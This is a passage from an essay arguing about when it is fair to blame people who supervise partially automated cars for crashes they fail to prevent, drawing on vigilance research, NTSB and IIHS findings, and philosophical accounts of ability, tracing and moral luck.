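A company could therefore run the better car about as safely as people drive their own cars, while expecting its safety drivers to miss one failure in six. The instructor analogy is a fair defence of such a test programme, because it concerns the risk to the public. It gives much weaker grounds for blaming a safety driver who misses a failure after a year without one, because the company allowed for such misses in its own safety calculation. This reasoning does not excuse a driver who was watching her phone against orders, or a sentry who lay down to sleep.

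## What can reasonably be asked of a supervisor instead

Carmakers and employers have long had reason to know that people are bad at watching over reliable machines. The argument's fifth premise also requires that they could have arranged the work differently. Whether they could have depends on what the alternatives are and how well they work.

In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted the alternatives into six areas. Three raters went through 34 publications on keeping people attentive while they supervise machines and judged which areas each one favoured. An area received one point when it was a rater's first choice and half a point when it was the second.

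| Area | Example | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the supervising role | Sell no car that drives while its driver has to watch | 3 |
| Reduce the role in fact | Limit how long or where the automation runs | 33.5 |
| Reduce the role as the driver experiences it | Let her steer, with automation as a hidden backup | 5.5 |
| Train, select or reward supervisors | Teach drivers what the system cannot do | 23.5 |
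| Support the supervisor's thinking | Show clearly what the automation is doing | 34 |
| Use the surroundings and the task | Show how the car is moving relative to other traffic | 32 |

The points measure what researchers recommend, not what works. Only two of the 34 publications earned any points for avoiding the supervising role. But Cabrall and colleagues had searched for ways of keeping attention "in supervisory control", and such a search would seldom find a paper that advises against supervision altogether. Only two of the publications dealt with cars. The three raters often disagreed, and made the same first choice for only six publications.

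### Shorter watches and a second person

The simplest change is to have supervisors watch for shorter periods. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *Designing for human attention*, report that air traffic controllers now take breaks at intervals based on vigilance research. A motorist has nobody to take over from her, but her car could return the driving to her from time to time. Many cars already have timers that suggest a rest after a long drive, and Cabrall and colleagues think makers could adapt them to supervised driving.

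Some experiments support returning control to people periodically. In the 1990s Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found that people monitored automation better after a spell of manual control. Scallen and colleagues switched people between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles, but only by working harder and favouring one task over the others. In a later driving simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better when the automation returned control at fixed intervals than when it did so because they had looked away for too long.

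However, breaks can only reverse a decline caused by a long watch. The airline pilots in Casner and Schooler's study did no worse as time went on, so shorter watches would probably have helped them little. Help with the other duties that interrupted them might have done more.

In a test car, a second employee can handle the log and the screens while the first watches the road. Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one before its fatal crash in Tempe. Even with several crew members present, though, vigilance failures contribute to about a fifth of aviation incidents, according to an estimate cited by Sharpe and Tyndall. They also describe hospitals where software flags cases for another review if staff completed them when lapses were likely. This works for decisions that can wait an hour, but a review would come too late to correct a steering error.

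### Giving the driver something to do

A driver who has to steer a little has a reason to look at the road. In one form of shared control, the car signals a movement through the steering wheel and the driver has to complete it. Mulder and colleagues found in a simulator that this made driving safer and steering steadier.

A simpler version lets the driver adjust the steering without switching the automation off. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would stay hands-free when the traffic looked risky. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people hesitate to intervene if they have to switch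 the system back on each time. But the survey recorded only what owners said they would do, and people who buy cars with shared steering, such as Fords, may differ in other ways from people who buy cars without it, such as Teslas.

Don Norman suggested in 2007 that a car could be made to feel loose and wobbly, while remaining under precise control, so that its driver would take more care. Cabrall and colleagues doubt that carmakers want their products to feel dangerous, and note that some people would call the idea deceptive. Price and colleagues tried an honest variant in a simulator, where the car kept less tightly to the middle of its lane when the automation was less capable, and drivers' trust changed accordingly.

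The driver could also do all the driving while the machine monitors for her mistakes, which is the reversal of roles that the Fitts group recommended in 1951. Automatic emergency braking already works this way. IIHS (2024) found that Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49 per cent less often than Rogues without any crash avoidance features. The machine monitors for a rare event, and boredom doesn't affect its performance. This is the strongest evidence for the fifth premise, because makers already sell the alternative. The driver does lose the convenience of not having to steer.

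### What a camera can check

Makers that still rely on a driver to supervise can at least check whether the driver is watching. Cabrall and colleagues compared seven partially automated systems on sale around 2017 and found that only one, from General Motors, used a camera facing the driver. The others mostly inferred attention from the steering, and one did not react to inattention. Tesla's system had the most warning stages but took about 37 seconds to go from the first to the last.

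IIHS later published a much stricter standard. A system should detect when the driver's face is not towards the road or her hands are not ready to steer. It should then give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds, and add a third kind or begin to slow the car within 20. If she still does not respond, it should be slowing the car by 35 seconds, and it should call for help and stay off for the rest of the drive.

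IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. In one test, the driver looked away and held a phone-sized foam block in both hands. The best system, from Lexus, sounded an alert after four seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven others gave at most one kind of alert in the first 15 seconds. No system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each, so each maker could have copied a safeguard that a competitor was already selling. IIHS thought some fixes might need only a software update.

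Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how a driver can satisfy a camera without watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving itself in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, when it ran into a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs where the driver in San Antonio, Texas, was looking in the last five seconds:

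| Where the driver looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Console screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Console screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Console screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Each glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert, so the driver got no alert despite looking at the screen for four of the five seconds. The driver of a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier.

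In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was probably using her phone. The camera system could not tell whether she was looking at the road or at something between her and the road, so a phone held in her line of sight would not have set off an alert.

The Mach-E came very close to meeting every driver monitoring requirement in the IIHS tests and met all those for attention reminders, though it rated poor overall. But the IIHS test driver looked away and kept looking away, while the driver in San Antonio kept glancing back at the road. NTSB wants monitoring systems to judge the pattern of glances over a longer period. A rule requiring drivers to look at the road for at least half of any five-second period would have counted the San Antonio driver as distracted.

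Even a camera that tracked gaze perfectly could not detect whether the driver was thinking about the road. On Volvo's test track, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 28 per cent of the drivers still hit the obstacle. Sharpe and Tyndall describe laboratory work in which changes in pupil size predicted lapses of attention, but pupils also respond to light, which changes constantly in a moving car. A camera is good at detecting that a driver is asleep or reading. Once the maker's software has detected that she is not watching, the maker can hardly say that it was relying on her.

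### Warnings, limits and safe stops

An alert about inattention comes too late to save a driver from an emergency that has already begun. At 70 mph, a car covers 125 metres in the four seconds that even the Lexus system takes to issue one. The alert can only make the driver more likely to be watching when something goes wrong.

A car can also warn the driver about its own limits. Seppelt and Lee found benefits from a display that continuously showed drivers their gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it was closing, so they could see when the cruise control was nearing its braking limit. De Waard and colleagues recommended clear signals of failure after about half the people in their simulator responded inadequately to an emergency. But a display can show only what the system has detected, so it can't warn the driver about a barrier the car has not recognised.

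Makers can reduce this danger by restricting where and how fast the system runs. The Philadelphia crash happened at night in roadworks with a limit of 45 mph, and the Ford was doing 72. If an obstacle comes into view 100 metres ahead, as in the earlier motorway example, a driver doing 72 mph must start braking hard within 1.1 seconds to stop in time. At 45 mph she has 3.7 seconds. Enforcing the speed limit would more than triple her time to react, and she could not gain that time at 72 mph by trying harder. The NTSB criticised Ford for not requiring its speed-limiting feature to be on during partial automation, and for letting drivers turn off automatic emergency braking.

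According to Shepardson's report for Reuters, Ford pointed out that alcohol had impaired one of the two drivers and promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration". Ford's point about the driver's conduct is fair, but its software could have held the car to 45 mph whether or not she was sober.

Restricting where and when a system runs can make it harder to supervise. If it runs only on motorways in good weather, the driver supervises it where the least happens and where she is most likely to stop paying attention. Merat and Lee, quoted by Cabrall and colleagues, add that motorways are also where she has to regain control fastest.

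The car can also stop by itself if the driver does not respond. Of the 14 systems IIHS tested, only General Motors' slowed the car in time, called for help and prevented a restart. Three took no emergency action. A stop helps a driver who has fallen asleep, but the car has to end up somewhere safe. Both Fords hit vehicles standing in a traffic lane at night, and a car that stops in its lane creates the same hazard for the next driver. The car also has to detect that something is wrong before it can stop, so this remedy does not work for silent failures either.

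### Removing the human fallback

Google tried supervised driving on its own staff and gave it up. In 2012 it lent automated Lexus cars to employees outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. They promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was recording them. According to the project's October 2015 progress report, many came to like the cars but did not watch as they had promised. One turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It decided to build cars that would never need a driver to take over.

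The trial was not an experiment, and Google published anecdotes rather than counts. Still, these volunteers had more reason to watch than most customers do, because they had made a written promise to an employer who could see them break it. Banks and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from videos of people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads. They suggested that the driver should either drive or have no part in driving.

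Google's project became Waymo, which now runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with human driving in the same places. The comparison includes only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68 per cent lower. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper itself, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often.

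The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. The driverless cars had only 64 crashes in total, and the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which of them a person would have reported. The comparison also covers only Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

Removing the fallback is therefore possible, but so far only in limited areas and for companies that can afford it. It also does not avoid supervision entirely. Waymo first tested its cars with people on board, and 25 of its 89 reportable crashes in the study happened during supervised driving. A carmaker that cannot build a driverless car can still choose not to sell a supervised one. Cabrall and colleagues named Ford and Waymo as companies that had decided to skip supervised driving, but Ford later sold BlueCruise,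 a supervised system.

### Would withdrawing supervised automation cost lives?

An opponent may reply that partial automation could prevent more crashes than it causes, even if drivers supervise it badly. Adaptive cruise control stays farther behind the vehicle ahead than many drivers do, and lane centring could stop a car from drifting off the road. If so, a manufacturer that withdrew the system to be fair to supervisors would be letting other people die.

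There was once some evidence for this. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister body of IIHS that studies insurance claims, said in an early bulletin that Nissan's ProPILOT Assist was "preventing crashes". But when HLDI studied Nissans and BMWs again in 2021, it found no significant benefit from partial automation beyond that of the crash avoidance features sold with it.

In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) then looked at police-reported crashes of the same models. At first the Nissan results seemed to favour partial automation. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, rear-end crash rates were 49 per cent lower with collision warning and automatic braking, 54 per cent lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62 per cent lower with ProPILOT Assist.

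However, the apparent benefit of ProPILOT Assist was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on. The benefit was largest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were also more likely to have good headlights. Cicchino concluded that other differences between the cars or their drivers probably explained the result. In the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

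These studies could have missed a real effect, because neither Cicchino nor HLDI knew whether the system was on when a car crashed. Suppose drivers use it for a tenth of their mileage, and that this mileage would otherwise carry an average risk of crashing. If the system halved crashes over that mileage, the car's overall crash rate would fall by only 5 per cent, and if it doubled them, the rate would rise by 10 per cent. Either effect would be easy to miss. The cars were also five to 11 years old in 2024, and newer systems may be better.

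Crash reports cannot settle the question either. American carmakers must report certain crashes that involve partial automation, but they can report only the crashes they learn of. Tesla, whose cars send it crash data automatically, accounted for about 85 per cent of all reports up to the end of 2025. Ford learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from an internet message board. The NTSB concluded that the national database probably misses many such crashes.

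Present evidence does not show whether partial automation increases or reduces deaths overall. But the objection is weaker than it looks, because the good evidence of a benefit is for automatic braking, which a manufacturer could leave in the car after withdrawing lane centring.

### Training and selection

Makers and employers may not need to change the job if they can find or train better supervisors. Airlines taught their pilots how cockpit automation can surprise them and how their own attention drifts, and crashes became rarer over the same years. The timing does not prove that the training reduced crashes, but such knowledge is probably of some use.

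People also differ in how well they keep watch. Sharpe and Tyndall report that those with a larger working memory tend to do better, especially in demanding tasks, and that sustained attention does not start to decline until the mid-forties. An employer can use tests to choose safety drivers, but a carmaker sells to anyone with a licence. Older drivers are among those with the most to gain from automation, and Parasuraman and Giambra found that practice did less to prevent the vigilance decrement in older people.

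Medical checks can matter more than either. In 2013 a train derailed in New York, killing four passengers. The official investigation concluded that the driver had fallen asleep because of undiagnosed sleep apnoea, which a screening programme might have found. Sharpe and Tyndall begin their article with this case but treat the driver's lapse as bound to happen eventually. Equipment that slows a speeding train automatically would have prevented the derailment even with the driver asleep.

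If training raised the share of failures that a driver catches from 95 to 99 per cent, her chance of catching twenty in a row would rise from 36 to 82 per cent. Among 100,000 drivers who each meet one failure a year, misses would fall from 5,000 to 1,000. That improvement would be well worth having, but the maker would still know in advance that about a thousand drivers would miss a failure. There is also little reason to expect such a large improvement from the kind of training motorists get. Most of the drivers who hit Volvo's obstacle had learned beforehand that the car would not detect it.

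### Conditions for a fair supervising job

None of the remedies gives a supervisor more time in a silent failure at high speed except a lower speed, and several of the others work only for employers. But a maker or employer can combine them, and an inspector could check whether the resulting job meets these conditions:

1. **Enough time.** The maker lists the failures it expects the supervisor to catch and says in advance what share of people must catch each one. In tests, at least that share of ordinary users, who have been supervising for a long time and do not expect a failure, act before harm becomes unavoidable. If they do not, the machine has to handle that failure without them.
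2. **A limited watch.** No one supervises continuously for longer than tests of that particular job support. When the time is up, another person takes over, the driver drives for a while, or the machine stops safely.
3. **Freedom to intervene.** The supervisor can correct the machine without switching it off and has no other duties that take her eyes away from it.
4. **Monitoring that a glance cannot reset.** The system judges attention over a period of time, warns within seconds, and brings the machine to a safe place if the supervisor does not respond.
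5. **Limits in the software.** The automation will not run on roads or at speeds for which the maker has not tested it, or with emergency braking turned off.
6. **A record of misses.** The maker or employer collects data on failures that supervisors miss as well as those they catch, lets outsiders examine the data, and changes the job if people miss more than the tests predicted.

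## When a demand for vigilance is unreasonable

Three hypothetical drivers are supervising identical Level 2 cars on a motorway. The lorry in front of each car changes lanes and reveals a stationary car about three seconds ahead. The system does not detect it and gives no warning, and all three drivers hit it. The first, the daydreamer, has her eyes on the road but is thinking about a conversation from the day before. The second, the reader, is looking at messages on his phone. The third, the watcher, sees the stationary car at once, waits a moment for her own car to brake, and then steers too late.

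The argument's fourth premise is that it is unfair to blame a person for failing at something people in that position typically cannot do. Most of us would probably excuse the watcher, blame the reader and hesitate over the daydreamer. The premise does not yet support those verdicts, because "typically cannot" has several meanings, and only some of them would make blame unfair.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

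Someone who says that people cannot supervise a reliable machine may mean any of these things:

| Claim | Example | Does it excuse a miss? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do it | Avoiding an obstacle with 0.2 seconds' notice | Yes |
| People can do it now and then, but not reliably | Catching every failure for years | It excuses an imperfect record, but not necessarily a particular miss |
| People can do it only at great strain | Staying fully alert for hours | Sometimes |
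| People can do it but choose not to | Leaving a phone alone | No |

Some silent failures are impossible to catch. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a class discussion of a fatal self-driving car crash, in which the teachers asked whether a backup driver could be expected to react with 0.2 seconds' notice. At 70 mph, a car travels about 6 metres in that time. People take roughly as long just to press a button when a light they are waiting for comes on, so a driver who fails to react in time has done nothing wrong.

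On test tracks and in cockpits, people caught most of the events and missed some. This evidence mostly supports the weaker claim about reliability, that people cannot catch every failure, so demanding a perfect record from them would be unreasonable. But a driver who could not have caught every failure in ten years might easily have caught the one she missed.

Strain makes a task hard but not impossible, so whether it excuses a failure depends on what the effort is for and whether the person can stop. We expect a parent to stay awake all night with a seriously ill child. It is harder to justify hours of exhausting watchfulness when the only benefit is not having to steer. But strain is a better excuse for a safety driver, who may lose her pay if she stops mid-shift, than for a motorist, who can take back the wheel.

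A failing does not become excusable just because it is common. If nine in ten drivers break the speed limit on a certain road, they may still be able to keep to it. The Google employee who turned round at 65 mph to look for his laptop could have left it on the back seat. Makers and employers may still share the fault if they could have predicted such choices. The teachers in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* suggested that letting a backup driver bring a device for watching videos into the car was itself a safety oversight, and that whoever designed the system was at fault for it. That seems right, but the driver is still at fault too.

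### What one person could have done

The premise rests on the principle that "ought implies can": a person has a duty to do something only if she can do it. *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas, 2007) defends a version in which "can" means having both the ability and the opportunity at the time. A driver with excellent reflexes has the ability to avoid obstacles, but she has no opportunity to avoid one that appears 6 metres ahead. *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* discusses a definition by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji that also requires the person to be psychologically able. This requirement matters for supervisors because they usually have difficulty paying attention rather than turning the wheel.

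The principle is about duties, but the premise is about blame. A man who promises to pick up a child by car at five, and is drunk by four, can no longer drive there safely. On a strict reading of the principle, he no longer has a duty to do it, but we still blame him. Some philosophers therefore hold that inability excuses people only if they are not to blame for it.

"Ought implies can" also concerns what one person can do at one time, while the premise refers to what people typically do. Two examples from the philosophy of ability show the difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a good golfer misses an easy putt that she presumably had the ability to make, so a failure does not prove inability. In Anthony Kenny's example, a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in his life but still has no ability to hit it, so a success does not prove ability. On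 Volvo's test track, 55 drivers avoided the obstacle and 21 did not. By the same reasoning, neither result proves whether those 21 could have avoided it.

The philosopher Romy Jaster defines ability in terms of how often a person succeeds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises her view, a person is able to do something if, when she intends to do it, she would succeed often enough across the relevant situations. Suppose 90 per cent counts as often enough. A driver who catches 95 per cent of failures is then able to catch any one of them, but not twenty in a row, since her chance of that is only about 36 per cent. A maker who requires her to catch every failure is therefore asking for more than she is able to do, even though she was able to catch the one she missed.

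Jaster's definition also helps to sort the evidence. A lapse is evidence about whether people are able to watch only if the person intended to watch, so the daydreamer's lapse counts and the reader's crash does not. The situation also has to be relevant. A driver who catches failures in a short demonstration, when she expects them, may be much worse at it after a year in which the car has never failed, and her success rate after that year is the one that matters.

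Statistics can still affect how we judge an individual driver, because we can use them to work out how strongly a crash suggests that she was careless. Suppose 100 drivers meet the stationary car, with 80 watching the road and 20 not. If 28 per cent of the watching drivers hit it, as on Volvo's track, that makes about 22 crashes. Even if all 20 of the others crash too, slightly more than half of the drivers who crashed were watching, so inferring inattention from the crash alone would be wrong more often than right.

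### Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin on defamation by the state

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask whether a state may hold the user of an automated car responsible for a crash on the grounds that she had a duty to intervene. Their argument is mainly about false accusations of inattention.

They begin by granting that such a duty could save lives. If automated cars cut accidents by 15 per cent, and watchful users cut deaths by another 15 per cent, users would seem to have a moral obligation to watch. But under such a duty nobody could sleep on the way home, and many disabled or elderly people could not use the cars. The duty would also have to be limited to dangers that the user could reasonably be expected to anticipate in time.

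Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also ask whether people could fulfil a duty to watch the car and intervene, assuming it drives at least as safely as the average person. In Germany between 2005 and 2009, cars had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres. The user of a safer car would therefore be watching for an accident that might occur once in about 2 million kilometres, or once in about 133 years at 15,000 kilometres a year. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think few people could concentrate under those conditions. Users would also struggle to tell which situations the car could not handle, and might cause accidents by overriding it when it was right.

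Finally, when the state holds a user responsible for failing to intervene, it publicly declares that her inattention allowed someone to be hurt or killed. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who argue that the state has to tell the truth when it condemns people, and that convicting someone of conduct that is not wrong is "moral defamation by the state". Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply this point about criminal law in general to negligence, arguing that it is wrong to accuse a person of causing a death through inattention if she never had a real chance to do her supposed duty. They conclude that a duty to intervene would be "morally indefensible" once people can no longer do so effectively.

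The moral step in Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument is convincing, but their evidence that people have no real chance was thin. In a footnote, they cite research on an empty test track, where a quarter of the participants read while the car drove itself, even with a researcher present. Those people chose not to watch, so inability doesn't excuse them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin admit that only further data can settle the question. Volvo's experiment, published four years later, supports their claim better because nearly all the drivers who crashed had been watching the road.

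Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument also does not cover all the cars now on sale. One partly automated car in McWilliams and Ward's review needed its driver every 150 to 250 miles, at least 5,000 times as often as the accident figure of once in 2 million kilometres. Watching for something that happens every few hours is hard, but the accident figure cannot show that it is hopeless. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also accept a duty to intervene as an interim measure while automated cars are new, provided that it leads to fewer accidents than leaving the cars unsupervised. An opponent can fairly say that Level 2 cars are at that stage, since they would crash far more often if nobody watched them.

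However, a duty to supervise can reduce accidents even if some of the people who fail in it could not have succeeded. Suppose a fleet of cars would crash 100 times without supervision, and supervisors prevent 70 of the crashes. In ten of the remaining 30, the car's failure left too little time for anyone to react. The duty is well worth keeping, but the state would defame those ten drivers if it blamed them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would excuse such drivers, because they exempt a user when the average driver had no real chance "either in the particular case at hand or in principle".

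Most of Volvo's drivers avoided the obstacle with about three seconds to act, so the average driver does have a real chance, and this test does not clear the driver who was watching. But she was paying attention, so an accusation of inattention would be false whether or not she had a chance. The accusation is true of the driver who was reading and the driver who was daydreaming, though the question for the daydreamer is whether she could have helped it.

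Whether we can blame the man who was reading for the crash depends on how long he had to act. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on how responsible people feel when they oversee a machine, gives two usual conditions for holding people responsible for an outcome: their actions led to it, and they understood enough about the situation. With three seconds to act, he would probably have avoided the crash if he had been looking. If the stationary car had appeared only half a second ahead, he would have hit it anyway, and we could blame him for reading and for the risk he took, but not for the crash.

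### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

An opponent may reply that the daydreamer is responsible because of her earlier choice to supervise the car, even if she couldn't help the later lapse in attention. Nobody forced her to switch the system on, and she knew that she would have to watch it.

Philosophers call this way of assigning responsibility tracing. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray uses the example of Pete, who gets too drunk to control what he is doing and then crashes his car. Pete had control earlier, when he decided to keep drinking, so we can trace his responsibility for the crash back to that decision.

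A harder case is a ship's captain who slips into a daydream on a familiar route and hits some rocks. She seems responsible, yet she never decided to daydream or to do anything that made a crash likely. Matt King, whom Murray is answering, argues that tracing does not help explain responsibility for negligence in general. A negligent person is unaware of the risk she is taking. If we explain her responsibility for one negligent act by pointing to an earlier one, we have to explain the earlier one in the same way, and so on without end. King argues that if we can explain the earlier act directly, we can explain the crash directly too and do not need tracing.

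Murray replies that the two moments differ because Pete was able to think about the drive home when he was in the bar, but had lost that ability by the time he crashed. We can blame him directly for not using the ability while he had it, and tracing then extends the blame to what he did after he lost it. Murray suggests that the captain may have paid too little attention to the task because knowing the route so well made her overconfident.

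As a defence of tracing, the reply works for drunk drivers but less well for someone who turns on a Level 2 system. Pete did something everyone knows is dangerous to do before driving. The motorist pressed a button that the maker sells for this purpose and the state allows her to use. If pressing it on an ordinary motorway is negligent, selling it for use there looks at least as negligent, and the opponent has conceded much of the argument's conclusion. If pressing it is not negligent, there is no earlier fault to trace.

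The opponent could better compare pressing the button to borrowing money. Taking out a loan is not wrong, but it creates a duty to repay. Pressing the button may likewise be acceptable and still create a duty to watch. That seems true, and it explains why the reader has no defence. But if a bank lends to 100,000 people knowing that 5,000 will be unable to repay, and does not tell the borrowers, we would not put all the blame for the defaults on them.

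The duty also depends on what the driver knew when she took it on. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that drivers became supervisors because manufacturers put these systems on the market, without any legal or ethical deliberation about the role. They supervise complex and often opaque systems without strong training or clearly defined duties. Most drivers know that the manual requires them to watch, but few are likely to know that months of faultless driving by the system will make them worse at watching.

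Someone who knows more has less of an excuse. A driver who has caught herself drifting off twice this week, and switches the system on again when she is tired, is closer to Pete than to the captain. An employed safety driver also knows more than a motorist, and she is paid to watch. Still, promising to catch every failure would not make her able to do it. If she made that promise, she may be at fault because she should have known she could not keep it, but her employer had better information than she did when it asked for the promise.

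The opponent hardly needs tracing to blame the reader, because he picked up his phone moments before the crash. Tracing applies to the daydreamer only if she noticed her mind wandering and let it continue. Casner and Schooler's pilots seem to have had some control over when their minds wandered, so she may have done this. The watcher lost her time because she trusted the car to brake. We could trace that trust to her earlier trips, but on those trips she only saw the car brake correctly.

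### Vigilance as a capacity

Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, give the opponent an argument that does not depend on any earlier choice. In their example, Randy promises his friend Al to buy some bourbon on the way to the office, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and goes past the shop without stopping. He never decided to break his promise, and he may care about Al as much as anyone does. Al still blames him, and most people would think that reasonable.

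Murray and Vargas explain this by saying that Randy has a capacity, which they call vigilance, to become aware of considerations that bear on what he should do. They say he did not use it when it was reasonable to demand that he did. They accept that we can blame people only for what they could have avoided, but they think Randy could have avoided his failure because he had the capacity. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* explains that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also based responsibility for negligence on what a person had the capacity to do.

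Their contrasting case is Faye, who has lost her job and needs money for her family. She walks past a shop where she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. She could easily have gone in, but she could not have known that she should. Faye is not to blame for missing the prize, because in her circumstances she had no way to be vigilant about it.

The daydreamer's case looks much like Randy's. She had committed to watching the road and cared about doing it, but she thought about something else. If Randy is to blame for forgetting, even though that wasn't a choice, she can also be to blame for daydreaming she didn't choose.

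But the daydreamer needed a different capacity from the one Randy failed to use. He needed a single thought at the right time, and the shop was there to prompt it. Murray and Vargas add that people can help themselves remember by writing a note or setting a reminder. The daydreamer had to keep her attention on the road for two hours, and she could not set a reminder for the moment when her car would fail. The fact that people can generally remember an errand is poor evidence that they can sustain attention in this way. Her case also differs from Faye's, because the stationary car was in plain view for three seconds.

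Murray and Vargas also describe two situations in which a demand for vigilance is unreasonable. In one, the person has good grounds for refusing the role. If somebody is terrible at navigating, her friends should not make her their guide in a foreign city and then blame her when they get lost. In the other, the person's circumstances contain "systematic, competence-defeating features". For example, a good navigator has an excuse if she believes she is in Brussels when she is in Amsterdam, or if somebody forces her at gunpoint to lead the group down a blind alley.

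A motorist cannot easily say that others forced the role on her, since she could have driven the car herself. She has a better case under the other heading, because a system that drives almost perfectly for months, gives her no feedback on how well she is watching, and then fails without warning will predictably make people worse at watching. Murray and Vargas do not discuss such systems, and they might object that boredom comes from the driver's own mind, whereas the gunman comes from outside. But they accept a false belief about which city one is in as an excuse, and that belief is also in the mind.

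On their account, whether it was reasonable to expect the daydreamer to catch her car's error depends on how often the car made mistakes. If it made one every ten minutes, she was regularly reminded of what she had to do, much as Randy was. It was far less reasonable to expect her to catch this one if the car had not made a mistake in a year.

The watcher is a problem for the premise as well as for its opponents. She has the strongest claim to be excused, but the premise does not cover her because most people in her position would have avoided the crash. A premise about care instead of results would cover her: nobody can fairly blame a supervisor who missed a failure while paying as much attention as people can sustain in those conditions. The watcher paid that much attention, and the reader plainly did not. The daydreamer did if her mind had wandered for a few seconds, because nobody can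 prevent lapses that short, but not if it had wandered for ten minutes and she had noticed.

### Paying for the harm without blaming the driver

Somebody still has to pay for the damage, and an injured person needs the money whichever of the three drivers was in the car. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin compare two versions of a system in which the user has no duty to intervene but is financially responsible for accidents, because she chose to use a machine that puts other people at risk.

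In their Scenario A, each user is responsible only for taking that risk. Since everyone who uses such a car takes much the same risk, they all share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on mileage. In Scenario B, a user whose car crashes is personally responsible for the accident. Suppose 100,000 people own these cars, and 50 of the cars crash in one year at a cost of €100,000 each. Every owner would pay €50 under Scenario A, while under Scenario B the 50 owners whose cars crashed would each be blamed and have to pay €100,000, although they had done the same thing as the other 99,950.

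Scenario B relies on moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves. Thomas Nagel's example is a driver who goes slightly too fast and kills a child who runs into the road. We blame this driver much more than the many others who drove just as fast that day and hit nobody. Nagel thinks luck makes this difference only if the driver did something wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that there is no sharp line between a faultless driver and a slightly faulty one, since anyone who uses a car knowingly puts others at some risk. They say it would be absurd for chance to count for nothing when a driver is faultless but for a great deal when she is even slightly at fault. They reject Scenario B and recommend Scenario A.

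If luck should not count, the daydreamer whose inattention led to a death deserves no more blame than the thousands of other drivers who were daydreaming at that moment, which is not much. An opponent may point out that we do blame ordinary drivers who kill someone in a moment of inattention. Perhaps we are too hard on them, but they also have the steering to help keep their minds on the road, which the daydreamer did not.

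Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin designed Scenario A for cars whose users don't have to watch the road. A Level 2 driver does, but a state could combine that duty with shared costs. Insurance would pay the injured person without proof that the driver was inattentive, and the police could fine the driver for using his phone whether or not he crashed, so the penalty would depend on the risk he chose to take rather than on luck.

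A drawback of sharing the costs among owners is that the maker pays nothing. Suppose that better software would cost €1.5 million a year and save €2.5 million by preventing half of the 50 crashes. It would be worth having, but a maker that does not pay for the crashes has no direct financial reason to provide it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit makers' liability so that it does not stop the development of safer cars, but they would keep enough of it to encourage improvements. They would also hold a maker fully liable if it knowingly sold a car with a major safety defect because a repair seemed too expensive, as in the case of the Ford Pinto. It is debatable whether a car that relies on its driver to catch failures she will predictably miss has a defect of that kind.

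People may owe more than money after a crash. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish being blameworthy from being answerable, which means owing an explanation to those harmed. They are writing about people who delegate work to AI agents, but use drivers as an example of people whose role gives them a duty to guard against harm.

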